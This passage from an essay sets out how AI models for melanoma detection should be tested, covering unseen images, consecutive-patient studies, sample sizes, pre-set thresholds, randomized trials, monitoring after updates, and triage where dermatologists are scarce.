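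The next test should use unpublished images, which the model can't have memorized, taken with the cameras its intended users have. This test is inexpensive and would let researchers discard weak models early. They should also test whether misleading text changes a model's answers, because in the April 2026 study such text accompanying an image reversed nearly all of the models' correct answers without lowering their stated confidence.

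If a model passes, researchers can then test it on consecutive patients, meaning everyone who arrives with a relevant lesion during a set period. This keeps them from selecting clear pictures or typical cases. They also have to count unusable photographs and follow up lesions that nobody biopsies. DermaSensor's trial enrolled patients in ordinary practices but included only lesions that doctors were going to biopsy, so it only partly met this standard.

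Such a study has to be large. To show a sensitivity of 95%, with a 95% interval that stays at or above 90%, researchers need about 140 melanomas, the number in Birmingham's results for version A of DERM. If 2.3% of the lesions are melanomas, as in the English general practices, the study needs about 6,100 lesions. At 1%, it needs 14,000.

Researchers should choose the threshold before they see these results. In DermaSensor's melanoma study, counting only scores of 7 to 10 as positive would have lowered the sensitivity from 95.5% to 86.4% and raised the specificity from 32.5% to 67.2%, as Dermatology Times (2025) reports. The test would have missed four more melanomas but raised far fewer false alarms. Either threshold might be defensible, but a maker who chose after seeing the results could pick whichever made the product look better. For a chatbot that reports its confidence, the rule might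 be to refer every patient whose lesion it calls benign with less than 90% confidence. Researchers would have to set that number on one group of patients and test it on another.

While the model is being tested on patients, their doctors should work as usual without seeing its answers. This gives a fair comparison with usual care, because the doctors can examine the patients in person. For home use, usual care may mean asking a pharmacist, waiting to see whether the mole changes, or doing nothing. Comparing the model with dermatologists who see only a cropped picture doesn't show how it compares with usual care in the clinic or at home.

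If the model still looks useful, a prospective trial can show what happens when people act on its answers. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign patients or clinics to use it or not. They should measure how thick melanomas are at diagnosis, how soon treatment begins, and how many extra visits and biopsies follow. A trial that only counted melanomas would need about 68,000 people in each group, roughly seven times as many as in the SkinVision trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one-year diagnoses from 0.31% to 0.40%. A trial among patients who already have a suspicious lesion could be much smaller.

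Monitoring has to continue after approval and start again with each update. The DERM results show that an update can improve specificity while causing the model to miss more lesions of another kind. Before switching versions, a clinic could run both on the same recent patients and examine every disagreement. It also needs to follow the patients it sends home, for example by checking cancer registries a year or two later, because the melanomas the model missed would otherwise be the least likely to appear in its record.

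### Where dermatologists are scarce

Waiting for all of this evidence can also harm patients. Jaklitsch and colleagues note that patients can wait a long time for an appointment about a suspicious lesion, and are often the first to notice a skin cancer. In places with few dermatologists, the realistic alternative to an imperfect model may be no assessment. If only 20% of people with melanoma would otherwise see a doctor, and half of those would stay home after a benign answer, the earlier formula gives a break-even sensitivity of 11%, which most of the models in the published tests easily exceed.

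The strongest result for a general-purpose model also supports this argument. On Boostani's hospital photographs, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 79.4%, close to the targets that none of the ten consumer apps met together. Suppose 10,000 people each have one worrying mole, 100 of the moles are melanomas, and the only clinic can see 1,000 people. Choosing patients at random would find about 10 melanomas. Choosing at random among the people GPT-4o flagged would find about 43.

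This gain depends on accuracy that may not hold elsewhere. If the model performed as GPT-4o did on HAM10000, it would flag 8,175 of the 10,000 people, and the clinic's 1,000 appointments would find about 12 melanomas, hardly more than random selection would. The break-even formula doesn't cover this case because it holds only if everyone the model flags can see a doctor. False alarms do the most damage where appointments are scarce, since each one can take an appointment from someone with cancer. The Dutch trial's lack of benefit is weaker evidence here because its participants could see a GP. However, the extra visits for benign lesions would be harder for an overstretched clinic to absorb.

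A shortage is therefore a good reason to start testing sooner, and perhaps to accept a lower sensitivity than a well-staffed clinic would, but not to skip the local test. That test can be fairly cheap if the model first runs on patients the clinic is already seeing, without affecting their care. The clinic could then use the model to move some people up the waiting list without removing anyone from it. This could still delay care for a person whose melanoma the model classified as benign, so the clinic would need to limit how long anyone waits.
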